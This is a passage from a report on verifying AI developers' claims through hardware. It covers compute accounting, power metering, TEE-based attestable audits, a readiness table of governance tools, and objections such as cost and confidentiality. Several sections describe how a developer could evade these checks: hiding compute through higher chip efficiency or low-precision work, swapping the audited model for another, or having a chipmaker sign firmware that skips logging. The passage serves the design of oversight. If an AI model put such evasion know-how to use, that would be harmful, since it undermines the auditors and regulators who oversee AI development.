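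Compute accounting provides good evidence about the scale of training but almost none about whether particular data was used. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could check a rule about 90% of a large model's training data, but not necessarily one about all of it, because breaking that rule could take only a small amount of computing. A promise never to train on customers' prompts is a rule about all of the data, so these methods might not be able to verify it.

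Even getting the unexplained share down to 5% would be hard, because the auditor knows how many operations the declared run needed but has to estimate how efficiently the chips performed them. Baker and colleagues report that chips can run at under 1% to around 90% of their top speed, depending on the task and the software. Suppose the auditor in the example assumed 40%, but the developer secretly reached 45%. The declared work would then have taken 6.08 million GPU-hours instead of 6.84 million, leaving the developer 1.12 million GPU-hours for undeclared work, about three times what the auditor thought.

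An auditor could also put a meter on the power supply. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured NVIDIA A100 chips to find how much hidden work a power reading can rule out. A power reading alone rules out very little, because hidden work could use low-precision arithmetic, which is faster and uses less energy. In the worst case, the hidden work could exceed everything the machine could do at the declared number format. If the auditor could also re-run the declared work and observe the chip's operating conditions, the limit on hidden work fell to about 6% of capacity. These results assume a perfect meter and that the declared work took place, so an unexplained share of 5% is optimistic.

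Devices that record the data moving between machines might detect smaller violations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures a cluster's network traffic so an auditor can later compare it with the declared work. The proposal doesn't cover undeclared clusters.

### Linking a safety test to the model in use

An auditor may also want to know that a model passed a safety test and that the public is using the same model. A provider could submit a cautious model for testing and serve a different one.

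*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a TEE. The provider and the auditor first check the TEE's attestation. The provider then uploads its encrypted model, and the auditor the encrypted test program and questions. Neither can see what the other uploaded, so the provider can't train the model on the questions and the auditor can't copy the weights. The TEE runs the test, and the hardware signs a statement that links hashes of the model, program and questions to the score. The statement goes into a public log.

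When a user later runs the model, a TEE loads it and stops if the model's hash doesn't match the one in the log. The user sends an encrypted prompt and gets an answer with a signed statement covering the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the test score. If the answer is dangerous, the user can show a regulator that the audited model produced it. Users who check the statements would also notice if the provider had switched models.

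Schnabl and colleagues tested the design with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These run on ordinary processors with limited memory, so the researchers compressed the weights to 4 bits each. They ran three tests of 500 prompts each, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. The compressed model got 51.4% of the knowledge questions right, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU.

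| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed model in a TEE, four processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Compressed model without a TEE, four processor cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Uncompressed model on a GPU without a TEE | $0.12 | 202 |

The TEE roughly doubled the cost, and using ordinary processors instead of a GPU multiplied it by about 22, making the audited model about 48 times as expensive as the GPU version. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with confidential computing to reduce the overhead to about five times. Later measurements on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips suggest it could be much lower.

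The design also lets a provider test a compressed model and serve the original, with a signed record that the compressed model was made from the original. The test score then only approximates the original's score, because compression can change how a model behaves, as the unlearning experiments showed.

An attestable audit tests the finished model's behaviour, not its training data. A model trained on the law firm's prompts could get the same score as one that wasn't. To check the training itself, an auditor would need something like PAL\*M's signed dataset hashes or the block-by-block checks that Jin and colleagues designed for fine-tuning. Each block can be checked independently, so an auditor with many TEEs could check them in parallel.

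### Which tools are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms in April, mostly for overseeing training. In September, Ansari rated another 20 for overseeing models in use. The table gives the ratings most relevant to an auditor.

| Tool | Stage | Readiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Training | Deployable now | Needs many staff and isn't continuous |
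| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Training | Deployable now | Leave out privately owned machines |
| Power monitoring | Training | Deployable for rough detection | Can't tell AI training from, say, climate modelling |
| Chip registry | Training | Near-term | Doesn't show what the chips did |
| Counting operations on the chip | Training | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Attesting a training run in TEEs | Training | Needs research | Hard to extend to thousands of chips |
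| Proof of training | Training | Needs research | No secure and efficient method yet |
| Reports of capability tests | Use | Deployable now | The provider describes its own tests |
| Attested inference | Use | Near-term | Major interfaces don't offer it |
| Hardware certificate for each answer | Use | Needs research | Key parts are missing |
| Zero-knowledge proof of each answer | Use | Needs research | No major provider offers it |

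Most of the tools an auditor could use today are among those that reveal the least about a model's training data. A way to count operations on the chip might take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful.

For models in use, Ansari found that 15 of the 20 mechanisms rely on technology already in commercial service. But "deployable" in that survey means the technology exists, not that an auditor could rely on it against someone trying to cheat. Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state running the model. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second rater assessed seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two.

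Some of the most practical methods rely on people rather than chips. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need relatively little preparation. A large training run involves hundreds of people, any of whom might notice that customer logs had entered the data. These methods are less likely to work for a small fine-tune, which may involve only two or three people, all of whom may be loyal to the provider.

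### Reasons to build them, and objections

Useful and dangerous models train on the same chips. Shavit argues that a government unable to tell the two apart may ban sales of the chips altogether, as the United States did when it barred sales of its most advanced chips to China. Rival states may also both want limits on dangerous training but refuse to go first unless they can check on each other. Many of the features needed for verification are useful anyway, since they help protect model weights from theft and cloud customers from their hosts. Companies could start by publishing hashes of their training transcripts.

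Developers' most serious objection is probably confidentiality, because the evidence includes their weights, data and methods. A trusted cluster reduces the risk, but both sides have to guard it, and even repeated pass-or-fail results can leak a little information. Governments worry about tools that can also switch chips off remotely, and Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving a few exporters that power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

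The cost of these tools depends on how much hardware has to change. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Shavit's scheme would add smaller running costs for pausing chips, storing checkpoints and repeating parts of the training. Developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one.

The chipmaker is another weak point. In Shavit's scheme, chips run only firmware that their maker has signed, so a maker working with its own government could sign a version that skips the logging. Ansari worries more about this kind of compromise than about attacks on individual chips, because one flaw added at the design stage or in the factory could affect a whole production run. Publishing the designs of the chips' security components and putting the monitoring in separate devices that both sides have inspected would each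 help.

Such devices could also be fitted to some of the AI chips sold before any scheme begins. Shavit noted in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of these chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find them all. Consumer graphics cards are even harder to cover, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international agreements, is limited to specialised AI chips. Training also no longer has to happen in one place. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections.
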